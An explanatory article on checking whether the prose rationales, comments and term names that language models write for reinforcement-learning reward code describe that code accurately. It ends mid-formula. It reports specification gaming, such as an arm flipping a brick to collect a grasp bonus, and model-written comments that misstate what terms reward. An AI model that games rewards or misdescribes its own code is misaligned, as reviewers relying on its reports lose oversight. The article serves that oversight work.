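# Whether a written rationale matches the reward code it describes, and how to check

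## Reward code and the rationale written beside it

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot arm, the joint positions and the place of the object on the table), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A *reward function* is the rule that produces this number. The agent's own rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy so that the rewards over an episode add up to as much as possible. That sum is the *return*, usually with later rewards discounted:

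G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

Here T is the last step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away counts about 0.36 times as much as the same reward now.

Since 2023, several research groups have used large language models to write reward functions as programs. The model usually also writes a *rationale*, a prose description of what the reward should encourage. The rationale can misdescribe the code. Its accuracy is separate from the quality of the reward, so even a well-chosen reward can have an inaccurate rationale.

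### One reward, term by term

The simplest reward for a task is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts by moving randomly may never earn the 1, so designers add graded rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. A shaped reward typically combines several *terms*. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each term as meant to encourage or penalise a specific behaviour, such as keeping stable, moving fast or avoiding collisions. The constant that multiplies a term is its *weight*.

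A short example comes from Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, who print a reward that GPT-4 wrote for a simulated robot arm. The instruction was to pick up a cube and lift it by 0.2 metres. Apart from a small bonus once the cube has reached the goal height, the reward is

reward = −0.4·d + 0.2·g − 0.4·|h − h\*| − 0.01·‖a‖

where d is the distance from gripper to cube, g is 1 if the gripper holds the cube and 0 if it does not, h is the cube's height, h\* is the goal height and ‖a‖ is the size of the robot's action. Take h\* as 0.2 metres and ignore the small action penalty. With the gripper 0.3 metres away and the cube's centre 0.02 metres above the table, the reward is −0.12 + 0 − 0.072 = −0.192. With the cube in the gripper at the goal height it is about 0.2. The weights alone say little about influence, because the terms have different units: a successful grasp is worth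 as much as bringing the gripper half a metre closer.

GPT-4 also put comments in the code, labeling the parts as stages (approach, grasp, lift, maintain the height) and explaining that the robot should not take very big actions. Even in this small example, the comments differ from the arithmetic, because "stage" suggests a sequence while the code adds the approach, grasp and lift terms together at every step. Xie and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to sum the stages when it writes code without a worked example, and to separate them with if-statements when it has one.

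### How a language model writes a reward

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, describe a recent version of the procedure. The model receives the task in words, for instance to make the "ant" (a simulated four-legged robot) run forward as fast as possible. It also receives the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations, which shows what variables a reward could use. The researchers instruct it to state its design idea in one sentence, outside the code, and then to write a Python function based on that idea. In their notation the model, p, makes two draws:

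z ~ p(x), then R ~ p(x, z)

where x is the task text, the observation code and the instructions, z is the design idea and R is the reward code. So the rationale comes first, and the model has it in view when it writes the code. The function must return the total reward and a dictionary that lists each term under a name.

A standard learning algorithm then trains a policy on this reward for a fixed number of steps. Training produces a score for the task itself, such as the ant's forward speed, and a record of how the value of every named term changed during training. A formula separate from the generated reward computes the score. The model receives the score and the record as text, then writes another reward.

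RF-Agent keeps every attempt in a tree, where each node holds the design idea, the code, the score and the training record. Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against little-explored ones, picks the attempt to build on. The next instruction is one of five kinds: change the structure of the reward, change its parameters, combine terms from several high-scoring rewards, reason along the line of ancestors, or write a reward with a different structure. Gao and colleagues allowed 80 reward functions per task on one set of benchmarks and 512 on a harder set where two robot hands work together. A search took about 9 hours per task on the first set and 40 on the second. Few people would check 512 design ideas against 512 programs, so a human reader probably sees only the winning idea and its code.

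Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced most of this machinery in *Eureka*. They put the environment's source code, minus any existing reward, into the prompt and sampled 16 reward functions at a time. They trained a policy on each, gave the best reward function back to the model to improve, and repeated this for five rounds. They also introduced the dictionary of named terms, which lets software report each term's values to the model, a step they call reward reflection. The resulting rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka's opening prompt contains no request for a design idea. From the second round on, the model must analyse each term against the training record before it writes new code, so some reasoning in prose precedes every revision.

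Text2Reward, from the same year, gives the model a compact outline of the environment as Python classes. Xie and colleagues ask the model to explain what the task means and then write the reward function, and suggest adding comments "as your thoughts". The function returns a single number with no dictionary of terms. To improve the function, a person watches a video of the trained robot and types a correction. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards did about as well as, or better than, those trained on expert-written rewards.

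The 2026 survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* lists successors to this approach that work in offline settings or derive rewards from video demonstrations. The two 2023 systems mostly ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and RF-Agent ran on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so any error rates reported for these systems apply to those models.

### Where the rationale appears, and who relies on it

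The design idea is the most visible rationale, but much of the explanatory text is inside the program. A docstring at the top of a function describes the function, and comments annotate single lines. Variable names also describe the code. The name `smooth_movement_penalty` amounts to two claims, that the term lowers the reward and that it measures something related to smooth movement. Researchers then add their own explanations when they publish. In their appendix, Gao and colleagues follow each revised reward with a line on the key change, for example that the model had normalised the penalty for uneven hand movement.

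The amount of written rationale depends on the prompt. *MLREF* (2026) uses essentially the same "reward engineer" system prompt as Eureka, but requires the output to be a single JSON object and instructs the model to leave out its reasoning and any extra text. The reader gets only the names and any comments in the code, plus whatever else the format has a field for.

Human reviewers are the obvious users of a written rationale. Ma and colleagues want automated reward design to be compatible with human oversight, and both 2023 papers present readable code as an advantage over rewards that a neural network learns, which nobody can inspect term by term. Only someone who reads the code gets that advantage. A reviewer who is slow at tensor arithmetic or short of time will rely on the comments and names, and will approve the reward partly by assuming they are accurate.

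The model itself also uses the rationale. When RF-Agent revises a reward, the prompt contains the earlier design idea, code and training results. When it combines several rewards, the prompt contains several ideas. A false idea can therefore mislead the model in later designs, which is why Gao and colleagues call the idea's accuracy crucial.

Without the initial idea, the ant's score fell from 6.22 to 5.08, and the score on a task where a robot hand turns an object fell from 22.52 to 18.07. The second drop is more convincing because the ant's score in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 0.90. Both drops suggest that writing the idea down first helps the model, but they don't show whether a true idea helps more than a false one.

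### Four things and the gaps between them

It helps to distinguish four things, because each can fail to match the next. The *intent* is what the person who commissioned the reward wants the agent to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *rationale* is the text written beside the code. The *code* is the program that computes the reward, and the *trained policy* is how the agent behaves after training.

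A rationale can differ from what the user intended because people leave things unsaid. Xie and colleagues told their system to make the ant lie down but did not specify which way up. After seeing the result, the user added that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up". A rationale that repeated the original instruction would have missed what the user wanted, however well the code carried it out.

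A mismatch between reward code and trained policy can arise during learning. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward may perform very differently when only the settings of the learning algorithm change. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, warn that an agent may also exploit loopholes in the reward and never achieve the objective behind it. The policy then collects the reward that the code defines, but through behaviour that nobody foresaw.

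The gap between rationale and code, the subject here, is narrower than the other two and should be easier to examine, because both the rationale and the code are written down and anyone can run the code. It also gets less attention. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* calls for code that compiles, executes and accurately reflects the original intent expressed in language. Code can meet that requirement even if the rationale is wrong.

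People giving feedback usually don't read the code or its comments either. In Text2Reward, the user sees a video and a learning curve but no code. Ma and colleagues asked 20 people to choose between videos of two running humanoids. Both procedures compare the policy's behavior with what was intended. If the behavior looks bad, the viewer can tell that something went wrong but not where, and it can look good even when every comment in the code is false.

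### Where text and code separate

When the model writes the idea before the code, the two can differ from the start. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination can make the code depart from the idea without any later editing. A short idea can also leave out parts of the reward. One of their published rewards, for a task in which two hands pass an object, has five terms. Its one-sentence idea mentions closeness of the hands to the object, synchronised hands, a bonus for success and a penalty on excessive movement. It omits a graded term for how near the object is to its goal, which can be worth as much as the success bonus.

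Fixing errors can also introduce a mismatch between the rationale and the code. When generated code crashes, the model can be shown the error message and asked to fix the function. Text2Reward repeats this until the code runs, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, warn that such feedback may lead the model "to alter the original logic to correct the error". For example, a comment might describe a penalty on joint torque, but the code crashes because the environment exposes no torque variable. If the model substitutes joint velocity and leaves the comment unchanged, the code runs but the comment is now false.

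Sun and colleagues avoid repair in their own system, CARD, which runs a quick execution test, discards any function that fails and asks the model for a new one. Eureka instead relies on drawing many samples. With 16, at least one ran in the first round in every environment tested. Both methods avoid the risk that a repair introduces, but neither checks whether the rationale matches the code, since a term with the wrong sign runs as well as one with the right sign.

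Ordinary, deliberate revision can also change what a term encourages without changing its name. Ma and colleagues give an example from a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. In the early version, `distance_reward` is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, added with a plus sign, so it grows as the fingers move away. In the revised version, it is an exponential that shrinks with distance, so it grows as the fingers move closer.

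Changes of weight are harder to notice. In one RF-Agent revision of the object-passing reward, the model doubled the success bonus, halved the distance within which the bonus applies, halved the penalty for uneven hands, and kept the names of the terms the same. The description "Rewards success and balanced hands" is still true after that edit, but an unchanged sentence about which of the two matters more could have become false. In RF-Agent, the model writes a new design idea for each new reward, while names and many comments carry over from the parent reward.

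Little in the loop corrects mismatches between text and code. The search keeps a reward because the trained policy scored well, and a wrong comment doesn't lower that score. RF-Agent is an exception because the model rewrites the design idea once the code runs. Without such a step, a false description is most likely to go into the next prompt when it is attached to a high-scoring reward.

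## What it takes for a rationale to match the code

A rationale usually makes several statements, and some can be true while others are false, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. Splitting the text into *claims* that can each be checked against the program works better. The rationale matches the code when every claim is true of the code and the text leaves out no reward term that matters. Whether the text also reports how the model arrived at the code is a separate question.

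Take an invented reward for a two-legged robot. The rationale reads: "Above all stay upright, walk at about 1 m/s, use little energy." The code computes

r = v + 0.5·exp(−θ²/0.1) − 0.001·Στ²

where v is the forward speed in metres per second, θ is the tilt of the torso in radians, and Στ² is the sum of the squared torques (turning forces) at the joints. The middle term is 0.5 when the robot stands straight and shrinks as it leans, to about 0.45 at 0.1 radians (6 degrees) and 0.014 at 0.6 radians (34 degrees).

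Two of the three claims in this rationale are false, though it looks fine on a quick reading. The text has three clauses, the code has three terms, and all the signs seem right.

### Six kinds of claim

Most claims that people and models write about a reward fall into six kinds, and each kind has its own condition for matching the code. Here x and y stand for inputs to the reward, such as speed or tilt.

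| Kind of claim | Typical wording | Condition on the code |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "penalises energy use" | The term has the same value in any two states with the same x, and a different value in some states where x differs |
| Direction | "faster is better" | r does not fall as x rises with the other inputs held fixed, and somewhere it rises |
| Threshold or target | "about 1 m/s" | With the other inputs held fixed, r stops rising at the stated value (threshold) or is highest near it (target) |
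| Structure | "lifting counts only after the grasp" | Until the grasp has happened, changing the height leaves r unchanged |
| Relative importance | "above all stay upright" | Moving x from its worst to its best value changes r by more than the same move in y |
| Completeness | the list of aims as a whole | No unmentioned term changes which of two realistic behaviours earns more |

Since the conditions concern only inputs and outputs, software can test several of them by running the code.

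The phrase "with the other inputs held fixed" limits which states are compared. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011), a paper on representing preferences formally, quotes a remark by Hansson about shopping for a table. When he told his wife that a round table is better than a square one, he was comparing tables of similar height, wood and price. "Use little energy" needs the same reading. Of two states with equal speed and tilt, the one with smaller torques should earn more, but a motionless robot need not earn more than a walking one. In the example, r falls by 0.001 for each unit of Στ² at every speed and tilt, so the direction is right.

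The energy claim holds if we accept Στ², the sum of squared joint torques, as a stand-in for energy use, as is common in robotics. Mechanical work depends on how far each joint turns as well as on torque, but a motor that holds a heavy pose without moving still turns electricity into heat, roughly in proportion to the square of its torque.

The direction condition applies to the total r, because an input can appear in several terms and one term can cancel another. The condition can also hold by a margin too small to matter. For example, the walking robot gains less than 0.00003 in reward by straightening up from a tilt of 1.5 radians to 1.0. "More upright is better" is still true there, but the difference would hardly influence training.

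The speed claim fails because the term has no target speed. Each extra metre per second adds 1 to r, whether v is 1 m/s or 3 m/s. A term such as exp(−(v−1)²/0.1), which peaks at 1 m/s, would make the claim true. The term min(v, 1) would fit a slightly different rationale, "faster is better up to 1 m/s", because it rises until v reaches 1 m/s and then stays flat.

A trained robot could still end up walking at 1 m/s. Suppose that walking upright at speed v gives this robot Στ² = 500v². The reward is then r = v + 0.5 − 0.5v², which is highest at 1 m/s. For a lighter robot with Στ² = 200v², the best speed is 2.5 m/s. The best speed depends on the robot's body and the energy penalty, and the code contains no preference for 1 m/s. Anyone who watched only the heavier robot would wrongly think the rationale correct.

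Structure claims concern when a term applies. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a person prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so the wine preference depends on the soup. In reward code, the condition is usually that a term stays inactive until an earlier stage is complete. The cube-lifting reward that GPT-4 wrote for Xie and colleagues fails this condition if "stage" in its comments implies a sequence. Even with the gripper empty, a cube that rises 0.1 metres towards the goal adds 0.04 to the reward.

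A reward that meets the condition appears in work by Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, who trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Their fullest reward has separate cases:

- 1 if the bricks are stacked
- 0.25, plus up to 0.25 for closeness to the stacking position, if the arm has grasped the first brick but not stacked it
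- 0.125 if the fingers are around the first brick but have not grasped it
- up to 0.125 for approaching the brick otherwise

Closeness to the stacking position has no effect before the grasp, as a structure claim would require. But the formula as printed does not fit a quantity claim, because closeness is defined using the positions of the two bricks, and the final formula uses the position of the fingers instead of the second brick. This is presumably a typing error, and a reader who checked only the order of the stages would miss it.

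An "only after" condition can also be harder to encode than an "only while" condition. A program can check whether the gripper holds a cube now, but it can't check whether a robot washed a pan ten minutes ago unless the state records it. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary reward, which depends on the current state and action, can express less than a two-level reward whose upper level also takes the previous subtask as input. So a rationale that specifies an order of subtasks may describe something the accompanying function can't compute.

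### What "above all" requires

Direction claims, such as "the robot should be upright" and "the robot should be fast", don't settle trade-offs. Together they imply that upright and fast is best and fallen and slow is worst, but they don't rank upright and slow against leaning and fast. Boutilier and colleagues point out that all-else-equal preferences in general have this limit. Writers use words such as "above all" to try to settle these trade-offs.

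In the example, the code fills it the other way. Upright at 1 m/s with Στ² = 200, the robot earns 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.30. Tilted by 0.6 radians at 2 m/s with Στ² = 400, it earns 2 + 0.014 − 0.4, or about 1.61. The tilted run scores higher because the upright term never exceeds 0.5, so at equal torque an extra half metre per second makes up for any tilt. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines this kind of *value trade-off* as the gain on one objective that compensates for a loss on another.

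As in the cube-lifting reward, the coefficients (1, 0.5 and 0.001) are a poor guide to each term's influence, because the range of each quantity matters too. If speed runs from 0 to 2 m/s and Στ² from 0 to 400, the speed term can move r by 2, the upright term by 0.5 and the energy term by 0.4. The energy term has nearly as much influence as the upright term, although its coefficient is 500 times smaller. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour would lower the speed coefficient to 0.28, below the upright term's 0.5, but the formula would still give the same rewards and rank all behaviour the same way.

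People can overlook an attribute's range when they assign weights by hand. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on whether people give an attribute more weight when its possible outcomes vary more, as decision theory requires. When people stated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. A designer who gives uprightness a large coefficient because it "matters most" could likewise overlook how much uprightness varies.

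*On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) defines X as more important than Y if any improvement in X is worth any loss in Y. By this strict definition, the robot's reward favours uprightness "above all" only if the slightest reduction in tilt outweighs any amount of speed. Decision theorists call such an ordering *lexicographic* because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same.

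A reward that returns a single number cannot in general express a strict priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains why with an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. Suppose that outcome is a fall, and that fast walking is better than slow walking when neither risks a fall. Fast walking then becomes worse than slow walking as soon as it carries any chance of falling, so no probability of a fall makes the two equally good. If single numbers described these preferences, the expected value of fast walking would change gradually with that probability and would have to equal the value of slow walking at some point. The paper therefore uses rewards with two components, where the second breaks ties in the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar view and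 trains agents on several ordered reward functions.

On the strict reading, "above all" would be false of nearly every reward program that language models now write, so a reviewer who applied it would learn nothing. The writer probably means something weaker, for instance that no speed the robot can reach makes up for a bad lean. Raising the upright coefficient from 0.5 to 10 would make that true. A tilt of 0.6 radians would then reduce the reward by about 9.7, as much as 9.7 m/s of speed adds. A tilt of 0.1 radians would reduce it by only 0.95, so the robot could still increase its total reward by leaning slightly to gain 1 m/s.

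Multiplication is another way to give one aim priority. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, divide a driving task into safety, target and comfort requirements, and multiply the score for each requirement by the scores of all the more important ones. Once the car hits a wall, a comfortable steering angle adds nothing to the total. They argue that a weighted sum treats the aims as independent and so cannot capture this dependence. For the walking robot, a comparable reward would be

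r = exp(−θ²/0.1)·(v + 0.5) − 0.001·Στ²

The upright walk still earns 1.30, while the leaning run drops from 1.61 to −0.33. But moving at 2 m/s with a lean of 0.1 radians and Στ² = 400 earns 1.86, more than the upright walk, so the priority is strong but not strict.

The priority claim is false on any reasonable reading, because the original code doesn't meet even the weak condition in the table. Tilt can change r by at most 0.5, while speed can change it by 2.

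### A true rationale for a bad reward

A false rationale is easy to confuse with a bad reward, and the stacking task of Popov and colleagues helps to distinguish them. While designing the reward, they found that the arm sometimes flipped the brick over, because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick upside down instead of picking it up. The paper uses the case as an example of behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective but misses the intended outcome.

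Whether a rationale for this reward is true depends on its wording. A comment that read "gives a bonus when the underside of the brick is more than 3 cm above the table" would be true, because the code does what it describes. The reward is still bad, because it doesn't match what the designers wanted. A careful reader might spot the problem from the comment alone by asking what else could raise the underside.

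Suppose instead that the comment had read "rewards grasping the brick". That would be false because it names the wrong quantity. Neither a brick lying upside down on the table nor one lying the right way up is grasped, yet only the upside-down brick earned the bonus. A reader who trusted the comment would probably miss the flaw, having no reason to think about flipping.

The published description of the grasp component falls between these two. Popov and colleagues describe a brick at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". The height condition describes the code, but the quoted clause is a claim about physics, and only that claim lets a reader treat height as evidence of a grasp. Since they ran into the flipping problem during design, the published version is presumably the repaired one. The claim about physics was wrong for the flawed version,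 and reading the reward code alone would not have revealed that.

Krakovna and colleagues' own account also contained a small mismatch. They wrote that the agent "was rewarded for the height of the bottom face", which sounds as if a higher face earned more. One reader wondered why the robot didn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one, where its underside would be higher still. Krakovna replied in a comment under *Specification gaming* that the bonus was a fixed amount once the face passed 3 cm, so extra height earned nothing. The description had the right quantity and roughly the right direction but left out the threshold, so the reader predicted the wrong behavior.

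A better reward would need more conditions. Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

### Claims too vague to judge

Some claims are too vague to be true or false. "Encourages smooth motion" is a common example, because a writer could mean that the program penalises joint speed, changes in joint speed, or changes in the motor commands.

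The choice matters because the versions can rank the same motions differently. For example, one joint might turn steadily at 2 radians per second while another jitters between +0.5 and −0.5 radians per second at every step. A penalty on squared speed gives 4 for the steady joint and 0.25 for the jittering one, so it treats the jittering joint as smoother. A penalty on the squared change in speed gives 0 for the steady joint and 1 for the jittering one. Most people would call only the second penalty a smoothness penalty, though "smooth" is sometimes used loosely enough to cover the first, which does discourage large, fast movements.

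Berducci and colleagues state their requirements precisely. Their car should "send smooth control commands to the actuators", which they turn into a numerical limit on how much the controls may change. They also define their verbs. An episode satisfies "ensure p" if p holds at every step, "achieve p" if it holds at some step, and "conquer p" if it holds from some step onward. Every episode satisfies "encourage p", even if p never holds, because comfort requirements are meant to be soft. They measure comfort separately, as the share of steps at which p holds. On this definition, no behaviour of the robot could contradict "the reward encourages smooth motion", though the statement could still be false of the code if the term has the wrong sign.

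A vague claim can still be judged. A sensible rule is to call a claim true if it holds on every reasonable reading, false if it fails on every one, and undecided if the readings disagree. "About 1 m/s" might mean 0.9 to 1.1 or 0.7 to 1.3, but nobody would take it to mean "as fast as possible", so the speed claim in the example is false. If the rationale says "smooth motion" and the code penalises joint speed, the claim is undecided, and a more exact sentence would settle it. "Penalises the squared change in joint speed between steps" is only slightly longer, and anyone can check it against the code.

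### When leaving something out is a mismatch

The harder disagreement is about omission, since any summary has to leave something out. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways that documentation can differ from code in ordinary software. In an *over-promise*, the documentation describes behaviour that the code lacks. In a *direct mismatch*, the two contradict each other. In an *under-promise*, the code does something that the documentation doesn't mention. *DocPrism* treats the first two as signs of an error and deliberately filters out under-promises.

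The main reason Xu and colleagues give is practical. They gave language models 1,991 documented functions from 20 open-source projects and asked in a standard way for any inconsistencies. One model flagged 90 to 97% of the functions and another 82 to 91%. A substantial part of the complaints concerned undocumented details that users of the function don't need to know, such as that it moves to the start of a list before reading from it. Genuine errors were far less common, but Xu and colleagues checked flagged functions by hand and confirmed errors in 11% of all the functions, which they call a conservative lower bound.

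The argument is convincing for most software but weaker for rewards. Someone who calls an ordinary function cares about the result and can usually ignore the steps. In a reward function, each term is part of the result, and training responds to every term whether or not the text mentions it. For example, the graded term missing from Gao and colleagues' one-sentence handover idea still affects training.

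If the walking robot's rationale said only "stay upright and walk fast", its claims about direction would still be true of the code, but omitting the energy penalty would mislead readers. They would expect an upright gait at 1.1 m/s with Στ² = 350 to earn more than one at 1.0 m/s with Στ² = 200. But the faster gait earns 1.25 and the slower one 1.30, because of the energy penalty. If the energy coefficient were a thousand times smaller, the penalty would change neither gait's reward by even 0.001, and leaving it out would be harmless.

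The completeness condition therefore depends on whether an omitted term changes which behaviour earns more, not just on whether the text lists every term. Applying it still takes judgement about which behaviours are realistic enough to compare. A term's average size is a poor guide to its importance, because some terms are almost always zero. If the code also subtracted 100 whenever the robot fell, the penalty would never apply in a good episode, yet it could easily be the main reason the robot learns to stay on its feet. The comparison therefore has to include behaviours the designer doesn't want, such as falling.

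## Mismatches in published reward code

Gao and colleagues' paper, published in the main track of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, has an appendix that prints twelve commented reward functions as examples of good rewards. Comparing the text with the code line by line shows that several of the descriptions are false. The captions don't mention the errors described below, which come from an independent analysis. That analysis uses the code printed in the appendix, not the code in the project's repository. Code can easily lose characters when someone prints, converts or copies it, and one lost minus sign reverses a term, so any verdict that depends on a single character or name is provisional.

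Nine of the twelve rewards are for one task, in which two robot hands side by side pass an object from one to the other. Six of the nine show how RF-Agent revises a reward. They are a parent, which Gao and colleagues picked at random, and one child for each of the five kinds of instruction. The other three are among the best rewards for this task from RF-Agent and two rival systems, Eureka and the method of *REvolve* (2024), which keeps a population of rewards and recombines them. The appendix prints three more of these "best" rewards for the simulated ant. A fault in one of these six may come from any of the three systems.

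### Smoothness without movement

The parent reward subtracts this term from its total:

smooth_movement_penalty = 0.01·‖p_L − p_R‖

Here p_L and p_R are the positions of the left and right hands, so the bars give the distance between them. The comment describes a smoothness penalty "to encourage fluid hand movements".

The formula doesn't measure movement. Smoothness concerns how a motion changes from one time step to the next, but the function receives only the current positions of the object, the goal and both hands. When the hands are 0.3 metres apart, the penalty is 0.003 whether they are motionless, gliding or shaking in unison. If one hand glides gently outward until the gap is 0.6 metres, the penalty doubles. The quantity claim is therefore false on every reasonable reading of "smooth", including a loose one that would accept a penalty on speed.

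This term also has almost no effect. When the object is within half a metre of the goal, moving it 1 centimetre closer adds 0.02 to the total. The hands would have to come 2 metres closer together to gain as much from the smoothness penalty. Penalising the wrong quantity therefore does little harm at this weight, but a reader who believed the comment would expect training to discourage jerky hand movements, and no term in this reward does. RF-Agent's rewriting step, which revises the design idea once the code runs, left the claim about fluid motion in place.

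One of the revisions gives the same error much more influence. Asked to change the structure of the reward, the model replaced the penalty with a bonus:

smooth_movement_bonus = max(0, 1 − ‖p_L − p_R‖/0.1)

The new code also divides the sum of all terms by 1.5. Moving the hands from 10 centimetres apart to 5 now adds 0.33 to the total, compared with 0.0005 in the parent code. The comment still refers to fluid hand movements. The bonus is always zero if the simulated hands can't get within 10 centimetres of each other. If they can, pressing them together may earn almost as much as a successful pass. One of the three best rewards for the task contains the same bonus under nearly the same comment.

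The model described this distance correctly in the revision that combines terms from several rewards. There, `hand_coordination_reward` is exp(−‖p_L − p_R‖), and the comment reads "Encourages closer hand positions". Because the comment is accurate, it helps a reader ask the useful question of whether closer hands are a good idea.

The parent's "hand balance" term has a similar fault and more weight. The term is −|d_L − d_R|, where d_L and d_R are the object's distances from the two hands, and the comment describes it as "penalizing uneven movement". If both hands are still and 0.4 metres apart, an object 0.05 metres from the left hand and 0.35 metres from the right gets a penalty of 0.3, while an object halfway between them gets none. The term therefore favours keeping the object midway between the hands, which could interfere with a task that requires moving it from one hand to the other.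 Someone reading "uneven movement" would have no reason to expect this problem. In one of the best rewards, the description of the balance term has changed to "even distribution of effort between hands", although that function also receives only positions, not forces or torques.

Another of the best rewards for the hands has a stranger quantity. According to the comments, two of its terms concern the orientation of the hands and compare "some angle" obtained from it with a desired angle. The simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers that each lie between −1 and 1. The code derives no angle from the four numbers. It takes the first one, q, and compares it with β, the direction in radians from the simulator's origin to the hand:

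exp(−|q − β|/0.05)

The direction from the origin does not depend on the object's position. The comparison also breaks the condition for a quantity claim, because reversing the signs of all four numbers in a quaternion leaves the orientation unchanged. For β = 0.5, a hand stored with q = 0.5 earns 1, but the same orientation earns about 0.000000002 if the simulator stores q = −0.5. If β is a right angle, 1.57 radians, no orientation can earn more than about 0.00001, since q never exceeds 1.

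### Terms with the wrong sign

The instruction to write a reward with a different structure produced a design idea that mentions "smooth trajectories", and with it the term

smoothness_reward = −exp(−0.2·s)

where s is the speed of the object in metres per second. The term is −1 at rest and −0.37 at 5 m/s, so it rises with speed. If "smooth" loosely means slow, the direction is wrong. If it means steady, the quantity is wrong, because a steady 5 m/s and an erratic 5 m/s earn the same at that moment.

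The cause seems to be an extra minus sign. The comment describes the term as the "negative exponential" of the object's velocity, which can mean either exp(−x) or −exp(x). Either would favour slow motion, but the code has both minus signs, so it favours fast motion.

| Formula | At rest | At 1 m/s | At 5 m/s | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−0.2·s) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.37 | slow motion |
| −exp(0.2·s) | −1 | −1.22 | −2.72 | slow motion |
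| −exp(−0.2·s) (printed) | −1 | −0.82 | −0.37 | fast motion |

Taken literally, "negative exponential" is a fair description of the printed formula. Only the term's name and the design idea are false. A reviewer who checked the comment against the formula might be satisfied and check nothing else. The reward could still be useful, since an object must move to change hands, and a term that favours speed may help it move.

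A sign error is harder to see when a term compares two time steps. The ant's simulator supplies a potential, which is minus the distance to the target divided by the length of a time step. If the ant moves from 10 metres away to 9.96 in a step of 0.02 seconds, its potential rises from −500 to −498. The new potential minus the old one is 2, which is the ant's speed towards the target in metres per second. One of the best ant rewards uses this difference to reward progress.

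Another ant reward, `target_closeness_reward`, subtracts in the opposite order. It takes the old potential minus the new one, which gives −2 for the same step. The code then applies exp(0.2·x) to the result, so an ant that approaches at 2 m/s gets 0.67, one that stands still gets 1, and one that retreats at 2 m/s gets 1.49. The name is wrong however the code uses this value later, because the value is higher when the ant retreats. The term favours retreat if the code adds it to the total, as the word "reward" suggests, and approach if the code subtracts it.

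The same listing contains a joint-speed "penalty", exp(−0.02·J), where J is the sum of the joint speeds. It equals 1 when the joints are still and falls to 0.45 when eight joints each turn at 5 radians per second, so the code must add it to the total to discourage fast joints. Adding the "reward" and subtracting the "penalty", as their names suggest, would give both terms the wrong sign.

The ant may still run with a reversed closeness term, because the listing also has a term equal to the forward speed v. If the total adds both terms at full weight and the target is straight ahead, they contribute v + exp(−0.2v). Each extra metre per second then adds 1 through the speed term and subtracts at most 0.2 through the closeness term, so running forward still increases the reward. Someone watching the ant would have no reason to suspect the closeness term.

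The remaining ant reward has a subtler problem, which is that it can favour running the wrong way over standing still. It adds the forward speed v to a heading term, 1.5·c·v, where c is 1 if the ant faces the intended way, 0 if it faces sideways and −1 if it faces backwards. The comment describes a reward "for maintaining the desired heading direction". That holds while v is positive, but if the ant turns round and runs the wrong way, c and v are both negative and the heading term becomes positive. At 2 m/s, the ant gets −2 for its speed and +3 for its heading. With the bonus of 0.5 for being upright, its total reward is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for standing still and 5.5 for running the right way at the same speed.

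The heading claim is false under the strict condition for direction, because the reward falls as c rises whenever the ant goes backwards. The claim about forward speed also fails once the ant has turned by more than about 132 degrees. Neither failure is likely to matter much if the ant starts out facing forward, because turning round would lower its reward. Either could matter if the ant is knocked over and gets up facing the wrong way.

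### Terms that cancel or vanish

A term can have a plausible formula and still do nothing because of a later line. One of the best rewards for the two hands includes what its comment describes as a "Penalty for low speeds". With s as the object's speed and a as its speed towards the goal (or 0 if it moves away), the code computes

p = −(0.1 − s) if s < 0.1, otherwise 0

velocity_reward = max(0, a + p)

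For a motionless object, a is 0 and p is −0.1. The final step changes their sum, −0.1, to 0, which is also what the object would get without the penalty. The penalty therefore has no effect on a motionless object, although that is surely the main case it was meant for. The comment on the final step, "Normalize velocity reward", doesn't indicate that the step removes every negative value.

The penalty still has a small effect on slow-moving objects. At 0.08 m/s straight towards the goal, the object gets 0.06 instead of 0.08. The largest loss is 0.05, at 0.05 m/s, while the term for closeness to the goal can reach 1. Testing only slow-moving objects would therefore show a penalty, so a check of this claim has to include an object at rest.

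The reward with the quaternion terms has a more complete failure. It contains a catch term, which a comment describes as encouraging the object to be close to the hands "with stronger feedback". The code first computes a raw score from the object's distances to the hands, in metres:

catch = −exp(d_L/0.2) + b − 1.5·exp(d_R/0.2)

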